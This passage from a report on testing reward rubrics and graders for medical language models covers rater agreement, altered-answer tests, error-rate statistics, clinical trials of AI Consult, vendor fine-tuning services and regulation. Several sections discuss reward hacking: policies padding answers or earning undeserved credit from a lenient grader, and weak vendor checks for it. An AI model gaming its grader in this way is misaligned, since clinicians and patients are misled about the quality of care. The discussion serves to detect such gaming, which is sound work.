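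A rubric can also record an improvement in one quality and miss a decline in another. Researchers at Dartmouth trained six models on more than 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians and had them draft replies to patients' messages. According to Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), the drafts could be more empathetic than the doctors' replies. But the models tended to diagnose and suggest treatment where a clinician would first ask questions, such as when the pain started or how bad it was. A rubric that rewarded empathy but had no criterion for asking questions would count these drafts as an improvement.

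### How much clinicians need to agree

Careful preparation doesn't guarantee that physicians will apply the same standard. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 108 physicians looked for errors in visit notes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The physicians received video training, reference examples for every rating and regular office hours. Two of them independently rated each of 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error, measured by kappa, was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the type of error.

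Low agreement alone doesn't refute the premise, since some of the disagreement may be random. Differences that follow specialty or setting are more serious. One useful test is to give the same pairs of answers to groups of, say, emergency physicians and family doctors, and measure agreement within and between the groups. If each group agrees internally but the two groups prefer opposite answers, no single reward can match both. The reviewers in *CLR-voyance* came close to splitting this way. A panel that talks until it reaches a consensus would hide such a split, so its members should record their ratings before they meet.

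### Answers altered in known ways

Ordinary answers make it hard to tell why a score is high. With altered answers, clinicians know what changed and can write down the expected result before the grader runs:

| Change | What the reward should do |
|---|---|
| Delete the advice on urgent assessment | Fall sharply |
| Multiply the medicine dose by ten | Fall sharply |
| Reword the answer and keep its meaning | Stay the same |
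| Add a true but irrelevant paragraph | Stay the same or fall slightly |
| Keep an answer written for a three-week-old, but make the child in the question three years old | Fall if the answer now overstates the urgency |

If a reward fails the first two tests, either the grader overlooks the change or the formula gives it too little weight, and the individual verdicts show which. If the reward rises when the irrelevant paragraph is added, a policy trained on it learns to pad its answers.

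Clinicians can test the policy the same way by altering the question and having the model write a new answer. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* describes a test of OpenAI's health product in which some borderline cases mentioned that friends thought the symptoms were nothing to worry about. That detail multiplied the odds of a less urgent recommendation by 11.7. If 10% of recommendations were less urgent without the detail, about 57% would be with it. Changing the patient's skin colour or gender had no statistically significant effect, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a small one.

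Real visits can provide a rougher check. AI Consult, the tool that Korom and colleagues studied, marks parts of a visit green, yellow or red according to how serious a problem it finds. Physicians who didn't see the colours found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose final treatment mark was red, 54% of yellow ones and 34% of green ones. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. A developer who used these marks as a reward would get some useful information about treatment and almost none about testing, and about a third of the visits that earned the full treatment reward would still contain a treatment error.

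### Comparing answers before and after training

Many rewards can rank a strong model above a weak one. Ranking the answers within a GRPO group is harder because they are often alike, so a test of the combination premise should use pairs from within such groups. If clinicians chose the higher-reward answer in 140 of 200 pairs, the true rate of agreement would plausibly be between 63% and 76%. The other 60 pairs are worth reading closely, because a disagreement about wording matters less than one about whether a baby needs to be seen tonight.

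A blinded comparison of the trained and untrained models tests whether the ranking still holds after training. Clinicians would read the two answers in random order without the rubric, choose the better one and rate the safety of each, because both may be unsafe. Including a third model, trained for just as long on a single overall rating, would show whether the rubric added anything beyond ordinary training. If training has made the answers three times as long, clinicians could guess which model wrote them, so some of the pairs should be similar in length.

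Scoring the policy on held-out criteria adds a second measurement. People who did not write the reward's criteria should write the held-out ones, because training can raise a policy's scores on criteria that resemble its reward while lowering its scores on physicians' consensus criteria, as happened with additive scoring.

### How many clean cases are enough

These comparisons are good at finding common faults. A serious error that occurs once in 1,000 answers will probably not appear in 200. Suppose clinicians review 3,000 representative cases and find no serious errors. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

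(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / 3,000 = 2.996 / 3,000 ≈ 1 in 1,000

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases. If the error rate were above 1 in 1,000, reviewers would find no errors in 3,000 cases less than 5% of the time, though the actual rate may be lower. A hospital that sends 100,000 AI-drafted messages a year could still make 100 serious errors a year, even if reviewers found none in 3,000 cases. If the reviewers find one error in the 3,000, the limit rises to about 1 in 630.

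Smaller studies support much weaker claims. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on 98 patients who talked to AMIE, Google's medical interview system, before an urgent primary care appointment in Boston. Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety. By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%.

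The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the limit for 3,000 clean cases is 1 in 800. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing, so an organisation that tries ten such models on fresh samples has a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

A representative sample is also an inefficient way to study emergencies. If 1% of messages describe one, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30, and even if the policy handles them all safely, its failure rate in emergencies could still be about 10%. Clinicians can instead collect 300 emergencies. If these resemble real ones and the policy handles them all safely, it probably fails in fewer than 1% of emergencies. Since emergencies make up 1% of messages, that limits mishandled emergencies to about 1 in 10,000 messages, compared with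 1 in 1,000 for the representative sample.

The test of ChatGPT Health shows why it is worth choosing cases deliberately. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports that it recommended too little urgency in more than half of the scenarios that physicians judged to be emergencies. In a random sample with 1% emergencies, a fault that large would affect only about one answer in 200. The chosen cases also need to include people who don't state the danger plainly, because every model that Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) evaluated on mental health crises handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

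### What an average hides

HealthBench illustrates the problem with averages. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), published in *BMJ Mental Health* in October 2026, identified 332 mental health conversations among HealthBench's 5,000. This is how some of them divide by topic:

| Topic | Share of the 332 | Conversations, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 |
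| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 |

If a model went from perfect answers to complete failure on all three psychosis conversations in HealthBench, its overall score would fall by about 0.06 points out of 100. Three perfect answers would also prove little, because the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be 63%. For perfect answers on all 15 conversations about suicidal crisis, the limit would be 18%.

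The analysis also compared mental health scores with overall scores on a sample of 500 conversations and found differences from −0.034 to +0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. These small differences offer limited reassurance about psychosis, because the mental health score mainly reflects other topics. Postpartum depression alone contributes 30 times as many conversations as psychosis. The paper proposes that benchmarks publish the make-up of each domain, results for subgroups and types of failure, and comparisons with human experts.

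An organisation that tests its own reward should report the number of cases and serious errors for each specialty, and for patient groups that might receive different answers, such as children, pregnant women and people writing in a second language. This can be expensive because it takes many cases. Supporting an upper limit of 1% on the rate of serious errors in each of ten groups takes 300 cases per group with no serious errors, or 3,000 in all. Taken together, those 3,000 cases support a limit of 0.1% for the average patient.

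### From approved answers to better care

Most published evidence on medical models concerns only their answers. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for clinicians in April 2026 after physician advisers had reviewed 6,924 conversations. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results*, the company said the physicians rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. These ratings are useful evidence about the answers, but a patient benefits only if someone reads the answer and acts on it, and that action changes the illness or how the patient copes with it.

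AI Consult is one of the few systems whose effects on patients researchers have studied. Penda's clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised internship, see patients on their own. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes against local guidelines as they type. A red mark opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before deciding what to do.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. The 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 notes without knowing which group they came from. A later randomised trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and made treatment failure within 14 days its main outcome. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) describes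 a blinded review of 2,000 of the trial's visits. The results of the two studies look different depending on which column one reads:

| Study | Quality as physicians rated it | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult | 3.8% not feeling better after about a week with AI Consult, 4.3% without; not significant |
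| Randomised trial | Clinicians with AI Consult about 70% more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis, a full note and a sound plan | Treatment failure in 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without; not significant |

The trial found no sign of harm. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports similar rates of hospitalisation and death in both groups, equal patient satisfaction, and lower spending on antibiotics with the tool.

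The tool may still affect patients even though the result was not significant. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 without. A simple calculation from these counts gives a plausible range of about four fewer to seven more failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, and accounting for the similarity between patients of the same clinician would widen that range. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in failures, also not significant. Since the raw counts show a slight increase, that figure presumably comes from an analysis that adjusts for differences between the groups. The direction of the result may therefore depend on the adjustment, which leaves it too uncertain to show whether the tool affects treatment failure.

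The physicians rated written notes, not the visits themselves, so a clinician who examined a child just as carefully but wrote down more could have received a better rating. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. Longer notes are less likely to explain why clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines. The improvement in decisions is probably real but may be smaller than the rated improvement. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

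### Trials of other systems

Other randomised trials measure parts of care that patients and doctors notice, rather than health. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report for the doctor. The trial included 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA alone, compared with 4.4 minutes without it, and these patients rated communication as easier (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5). Specialists rated the reports 3.69 for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 in the control group. But the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any useful history would have scored better. A shorter consultation is good for a crowded clinic if the doctor still learns what matters,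 but consultation length doesn't measure whether the doctor does.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave 2,113 people in China the same chatbot and randomly assigned half of them to short lessons on how to use it. The group given lessons scored higher on awareness of their own health needs (2.95 against 2.34). This is evidence that the lessons helped, but it can't show whether the chatbot improves on ordinary care, since both groups used it. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, compared usual care of complex heart patients with care assisted by AMIE.

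None of these trials compared models trained on different rewards. Tao and colleagues came closest, comparing PreA, which was designed with patients and clinicians, to a version of the same model with extra fine-tuning on local medical conversations. PreA did better, but the patients were simulated, and neither version's training is described as using a reward. AI Consult is a general model, GPT-4o, with a detailed prompt. Even if it had clearly improved patients' health, the trial would have supported the tool as a whole, including its warnings and the coaching Penda gave its staff, rather than the reward used to train GPT-4o.

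Because AI Consult can run on any model, a clinic network could test two rewards directly. It would train a version of the same base model on each reward, then randomly assign clinicians to one version or the other, with the same prompt, screen and coaching. Any difference in care would then come from the rewards or from chance.

### Whether outcomes must decide

The argument for using patient outcomes as the final test of a reward is that physicians can agree on a sign of quality and still be wrong. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that reliably prevented irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Many doctors expected this to save lives, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

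Ratings can also become a worse guide to the quality of care when people or models try to improve them. In the study by Korom and colleagues, AI Consult was associated with 12.7% fewer treatment errors when physicians rated the visit notes and 21.5% fewer when GPT-4.1 rated them. They suggest a possible reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Clinicians who spend weeks responding to one OpenAI model's warnings may learn to write notes that another OpenAI model rates highly. An ordinary check of agreement between raters would not have raised suspicion, because GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about errors in history-taking slightly more than physicians agreed with each other.

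The objection to using outcomes is that they are slow and noisy. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the randomised trial, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failure. By the standard formula, that is roughly enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. Switching between tools trained on different rewards would probably change outcomes less than adding a tool where there was none. If the difference were half as large, the trial would need four times as many people, more than the 400,000 visits Penda handles in a year. Ratings are far more sensitive. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. A trial could detect that difference with around 1,500 rated visits, or somewhat more after allowing for clustering.

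Those error rates also show that patient outcomes in primary care depend only loosely on clinicians' decisions, because many common illnesses pass whatever the clinician does. Physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, yet only about 4% of patients who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better. Some benefits also come too late to appear in a patient's result at 14 days. WEMU describes a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose whose raised heart rate triggered a warning from AI Consult. The clinical officer listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, a finding that may change the boy's life.

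Outcomes can even look better when care is worse. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. A reward based on patients not seeking care elsewhere could therefore teach a model to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

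Other parts of the system also affect patient outcomes. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in the group with AI Consult. The model had issued several red warnings that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. However, the software didn't display warnings reliably early in the study, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The advice would count as a failure if it were scored by outcome, although physicians reviewing it would probably have rated it highly.

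The objections are strong enough to rule out health outcomes as the only test of a reward, at least in primary care, but they don't make ratings sufficient. Clinicians can independently verify some events that happen soon after the answer, such as whether a sick infant reached a hospital in time, whether the pharmacy dispensed a dangerous dose, or whether a later test confirmed the diagnosis. A trial of two rewards could use these events as its main measure, together with blinded ratings of what the clinician did. It would still need to count deaths and hospital admissions, because these might reveal a large harm even in a trial too small to detect a modest benefit. Where health outcomes are frequent and closely tied to the advice, as with blood sugar in patients who adjust their own insulin, the trial should give them most of the weight.

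## How a clinical organisation could run the process

A clinic network could run a trial comparing two rewards only if it could get a model retrained, and most clinical organisations can't do that with the AI products they use now. An organisation that wants more influence can train an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines, supply the grader to a company that runs the training, or buy a finished product and set the tests and contract terms it must meet.

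### Training on the organisation's own machines

An organisation that trains its own model has the most control, because it picks the base model, the criteria, the grader and the scoring formula, and can keep copies of all of them. But it needs engineers and a secure place for patient records. The public hospital that uses CLR-voyance got its model by working with researchers.

Au Yeung and colleagues describe some of the groundwork. Their platform collects records at three London NHS trusts, and the team removed personal details from more than 2 million documents at one of them. They kept annotation in-house because an outside labelling firm would see identifiable records and wouldn't know the local abbreviations. They also fine-tuned an open model with 13 billion parameters on material such as the NHS website and national clinical guidelines. They consider its answers better grounded than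 GPT-4's, but give no measurements to support this.

### Supplying the grader to a training service

Vendors call their version of this training reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer uploads prompts and a grader, and the vendor's software trains the model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists medical diagnosis among the suitable tasks, but the company is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may end sooner, because it is only supported on o4-mini, and OpenAI plans to shut down that model and its fine-tuned versions on 23 October 2026.

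Other companies still offer this kind of training. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5 as models that customers can train. Microsoft sets its own retirement dates, so a hospital should check them before it starts. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* offers GRPO training for one Amazon model and two open models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. AWS claims that customers' data never leaves its secure environment, but it lists only US regions for these models, which could be a problem for a European hospital. Seekr, a smaller vendor, also accepts a language model as the grader.

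These services can handle strict scoring. Microsoft lets customers combine several graders in an arithmetic formula. With one grader for each criterion in the fever rubric, returning 1 or 0, a veto on urgent assessment would be

reward = A × (10A + 4B + 3C + 5D + 2E) / 24

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends gradual scores rather than pass-or-fail ones because gradual scores give the model more to learn from, which is a good reason to have few vetoes.

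The vendors' advice on detecting problems is less suited to clinical work. Microsoft tells customers to suspect reward hacking if the rewards on training and validation questions diverge. But the same grader scores both sets, so a model that has learned to exploit that grader can raise both rewards together. AWS suggests training may be unnecessary if rewards are already above 95%, but in discharge instructions the missing 5% could include the warning to stop an old medicine.

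### Documented uses in healthcare

The clearest published example comes from medical coding, which has something close to an answer key. Ambience Healthcare used OpenAI's service to train a model that assigns ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diagnoses. Groups of four or more clinicians agreed on the right codes for the test cases, and Ambience claims its model beat 18 board-certified physicians by 27%. NBC Miami reports that Ambience recruited the physicians itself. An Ambience executive says in Fierce Healthcare's *Ambience launches AI-powered ICD-10 coding assistant for inpatient care* that the company also uses reinforcement learning for hospital work.

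Less is public about how other projects train their models. Snowflake says it built a coding model with Veradigm, a health data company, in seven weeks, and that the model did up to nine times better on complex coding. It doesn't describe the method as reinforcement learning. Mayo Clinic is developing a broad clinical model with Microsoft, using de-identified patient data. According to TechTarget's *Mayo Clinic, Microsoft join forces on frontier health AI model*, Mayo will own the model and test it in its clinical environment, but the article doesn't mention a reward.

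Microsoft also offers a more closely supported service. Its *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning inside a customer's own security boundary, initially with help from Microsoft's engineers. The early customers include a drug company, Bristol Myers Squibb, and the customers featured in Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* include a phone company and an airline. Neither group includes a hospital.

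For open-ended answers, OpenAI (2025) published a demonstration that used criteria inspired by HealthBench as the reward. It used synthetic data, so it shows that the software can do this kind of training but provides no evidence about patient care.

### Buying a finished product

Most hospitals will buy a finished product, but they can still influence how it works. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* describes how Sentara Health, a system of 12 US hospitals, worked with the vendor Regard on a tool for case managers, who arrange patients' care after a hospital stay. During the pilot, the case managers asked for a summary of the last 24 hours. Regard added a second prompt to produce it, and Sentara says they now use that prompt most. A new prompt is cheaper than retraining and easier to undo, so it makes sense to try one first.

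A buyer can also use the contract to require notice before the vendor changes the model, the criteria or the grader, and to secure the right to stay on the old version until the buyer has tested the new one. The contract should state whether the vendor may train on the hospital's records and its clinicians' edits. The buyer should keep its test cases private, because a vendor that has them can train the model to pass them.

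### One cycle for discharge instructions

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft patients' take-home instructions, which a nurse or doctor would then edit and sign. The hours below are illustrative and assume that each draft takes six minutes to read.

| Step | Who decides | Result that stops the cycle | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | Clinical lead, with a pharmacist, a discharge nurse and former patients | Existing instructions rarely cause it | 12 |
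| Write and pilot the criteria | Criteria team | Clinicians still read a safety criterion differently after a rewrite | 36 |
| Rate 200 drafts | Two clinicians separately, then an adjudicator | They can't agree on what counts as a serious error | 44 |
| Check the grader | Test lead | It misses planted errors on a vetoed criterion | 20 |
| Train the model | Engineers, though the test lead can halt the run | Clinicians reject a growing share of the newly credited points | 30 |
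| Test on sealed cases | Test team | Any serious error, or more faults than in existing instructions | 60 |
| Release to one ward | Patient safety officer | A serious error reaches a patient | 24 |
| Review incidents and revise | Safety committee | Nobody can explain a serious error | 14 |

The work takes 240 hours in total. Choosing the harm and writing the criteria take 48 of those hours, and checking takes most of the rest.

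The harm should be specific. For example, doctors switch a patient from one blood thinner to another, and the patient, who still has the old tablets at home, takes both and bleeds. The team reads 100 existing instructions to see how often they leave out a stopped medicine. If they almost never do, the team should choose a different harm or end the project.

The main criterion could be "Names each medicine that the record lists as stopped, and tells the patient not to take it". A grader can check this against the record, and it is important enough for a veto. Another criterion could deduct points for telling patients to return to hospital with symptoms that the record describes as expected, so that the model doesn't learn to send everyone back. Two clinicians who didn't write the criteria grade 20 drafts with them, and the team rewrites any criterion the two interpret differently.

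Two clinicians then rate 200 drafts from the untrained model without seeing each other's ratings, and give short reasons. They may disagree about length, for example if a pharmacist wants every side effect listed and a nurse wants a single page. The adjudicator doesn't have to settle this, because the hospital can leave length out of the reward and let the person who signs the draft decide how long it should be.

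The test lead compares the grader's verdicts with these ratings. A pharmacist also takes some good drafts and deletes the instruction to stop the old medicine, to test whether the grader detects the omission. If it doesn't, engineers can reword the criterion, split it in two or try another grader. Training shouldn't begin until one of these changes works.

During training, clinicians read 60 drafts at each of five checkpoints. The test lead can halt the run even if the reward is still rising, because engineers may be reluctant to abandon a run that seems to be going well.

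The sealed cases are 300 discharges that the criteria team and engineers have never seen, some from a ward outside the project. The test team compares the model's drafts with the instructions that staff wrote for the same patients. If the model fails and engineers fix the faults the test revealed, the next version needs new sealed cases.

In the first release, a few clinicians on one ward edit and sign every draft. A signature is weak evidence that someone has checked a draft, so other clinicians compare 240 signed drafts with the records. The patient safety officer can switch the model off without asking the project team.

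The hospital's response to an incident depends on the cause. If the record given to the model didn't show that a medicine had been stopped, retraining won't help, and the hospital has to fix the data feed. If the rubric had no criterion for the error, the team writes one and repeats the later steps. If the grader gave credit for an instruction that wasn't in the model's answer, the team has to fix the grader before using its verdicts for training again.

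### Who should test the result

People who write the criteria tend to test for the dangers they have already thought of. Hospital staff may never hear that a patient couldn't tell the old tablets from the new ones, or that nobody answered the phone number on the discharge sheet. Family doctors, community pharmacists and home-care nurses hear about these problems, so they make good testers.

The people who wrote the criteria may also want the project to succeed. They can explain what they meant a criterion to cover, but someone else should choose the sealed cases and decide whether the model passes. A small hospital without enough staff for two teams could exchange tests with another hospital. Buyers should look for the same separation in vendors' evidence. Ambience's coding result would be more convincing if an outside group had chosen the cases and run the comparison.

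### Recording what produced the reward

The same answer can get a different reward if the hospital changes the wording of a criterion, the scoring formula or the grader. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the grader alone greatly changed how much undeserved credit the policy learned to earn. For every training run, the hospital should record the exact versions of the base model, rubric, grader and grader instructions, along with the scoring formula and training data. Without this record, nobody can tell whether a better score came from better drafts or from a more lenient grader.

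Vendors can force a change of grader. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) made GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, available as a grader for reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft has scheduled the model's retirement for 14 October 2026, less than six months later. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview versions. OpenAI also plans to shut down its Evals platform, which customers use to run tests, on 30 November 2026.

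Hospitals should therefore keep their own copies of tests, prompts and grading instructions. They can also have a new grader mark the 200 rated drafts before it replaces the old one. A hospital that uses an open-weight grader can keep running the same version.

Guidelines also change. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, advised that patients in their sixties decide individually with their doctors whether to take daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. In 2022, it advised against starting aspirin for this purpose at 60 or older. A rubric criterion written in 2020 that gives credit for offering aspirin to a healthy 65-year-old now rewards outdated advice.

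Deleting an outdated criterion corrects the reward but not the model, which may keep giving the advice it learned. Until engineers retrain and retest the model, the hospital can put the new guidance in the prompt and check that the model follows it, or stop using the model for that topic. If each criterion has a source and a review date, staff can quickly find the ones that a new guideline affects.

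### Using patient data for training

In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule lets a hospital use identifiable records for its own quality improvement without asking each patient. Research intended to produce general knowledge usually needs patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board. A vendor that handles identifiable records for the hospital needs a contract called a business associate agreement, and can use the records only as that contract and the law allow. The rule doesn't cover properly de-identified records. To de-identify them, the hospital has to remove 18 kinds of identifier or have an expert determine that the risk of identifying someone is very small.

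Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a hospital needs an ordinary legal basis for using health data and must also meet one of the law's specific conditions for such data. The European Data Protection Board advised in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Models can memorise cases, and Nagar and colleagues suspect that theirs memorised a heart-attack patient it kept describing. A hospital should protect a model trained on its records as carefully as the records themselves, unless tests show that nobody can extract patients' details from it.

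Synthetic records can reduce the risk. Snowflake says that it based Veradigm's synthetic training data on real records and that the project didn't access patients' private data. A hospital using this method should still check that the synthetic records don't reproduce real patients' records.

### US rules on devices

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A discharge draft that a nurse can check against the record may qualify, but the same draft sent straight to a patient wouldn't, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals.

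*Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance describes FDA's current thinking and isn't binding. FDA mostly deals with companies that sell devices, and it is less settled how far its rules apply to a hospital that trains a tool only for its own wards.

If the software is a device, a significant change can require a new submission to FDA. Under a 2022 law, FDA can approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The company can then make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

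For the discharge model, a plan could cover retraining with updated criteria and specify the sealed test and its pass mark. FDA expects planned changes to keep the device within its intended use. A company that wanted to send the drafts to patients without a clinician's review would probably need a new submission.

### European rules on devices and AI

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, which is already in force, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs review by an outside body before sale. A hospital can make and use its own device without that review if it meets certain conditions, such as having a quality management system and showing that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It also can't transfer the device to another legal entity, so the exemption doesn't let it share a trained model with a legally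 separate hospital.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical devices that need outside review. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

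Once the duties apply, a substantial change to a high-risk system will require a new assessment. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider planned the changes and documented them at the first assessment. An organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system legally becomes its provider. A hospital that retrains a vendor's device could therefore take on the vendor's duties.

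Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. In guidelines published that year, the European Commission said an organisation that modifies such a model takes on these duties if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A hospital's training run would normally use far less. The guidelines aren't law, and they don't affect the duties that come with medical devices.

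### Whether local control is worth it

Local control is most useful when the right answer depends on the hospital. Its clinicians know which clinic arranges blood tests and what the local abbreviations mean. They can also correct a recurring fault without waiting for a vendor. But a prompt can supply much of this local knowledge, so retraining makes most sense for faults that remain after the hospital has tried better prompts and data.

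Computing may be a small part of the cost. If a run takes 26 hours, as in the heart study, eight rented processors at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $624. The 240 clinician hours at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $24,000, and the engineers' salaries could be more than both. The hospital will also need to repeat much of the checking whenever it changes the model.

A single hospital also sees too few serious errors to tell whether a new version is safer. If it discharges 5,000 patients a year and one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, it can expect about five a year. Hospitals would learn faster if they pooled their incident reports and test cases.

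Local control can also make bad habits permanent. Suppose a ward routinely tells patients to come back for a scan that national guidelines don't recommend. Its clinicians may write the scan into the criteria and approve drafts that mention it. New staff then see the scan in every draft and take it for normal practice, so their ratings reinforce it in the next round of training. The sealed test won't reveal this if all the testers work on the same ward.

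Hospitals can limit this risk by labelling each criterion as clinical advice or a local arrangement, such as a phone number or a clinic's opening hours. A regional group could write the clinical criteria from published guidelines and have outside specialists review them. Each hospital would supply its local arrangements in the prompt, just as it would supply its formulary.
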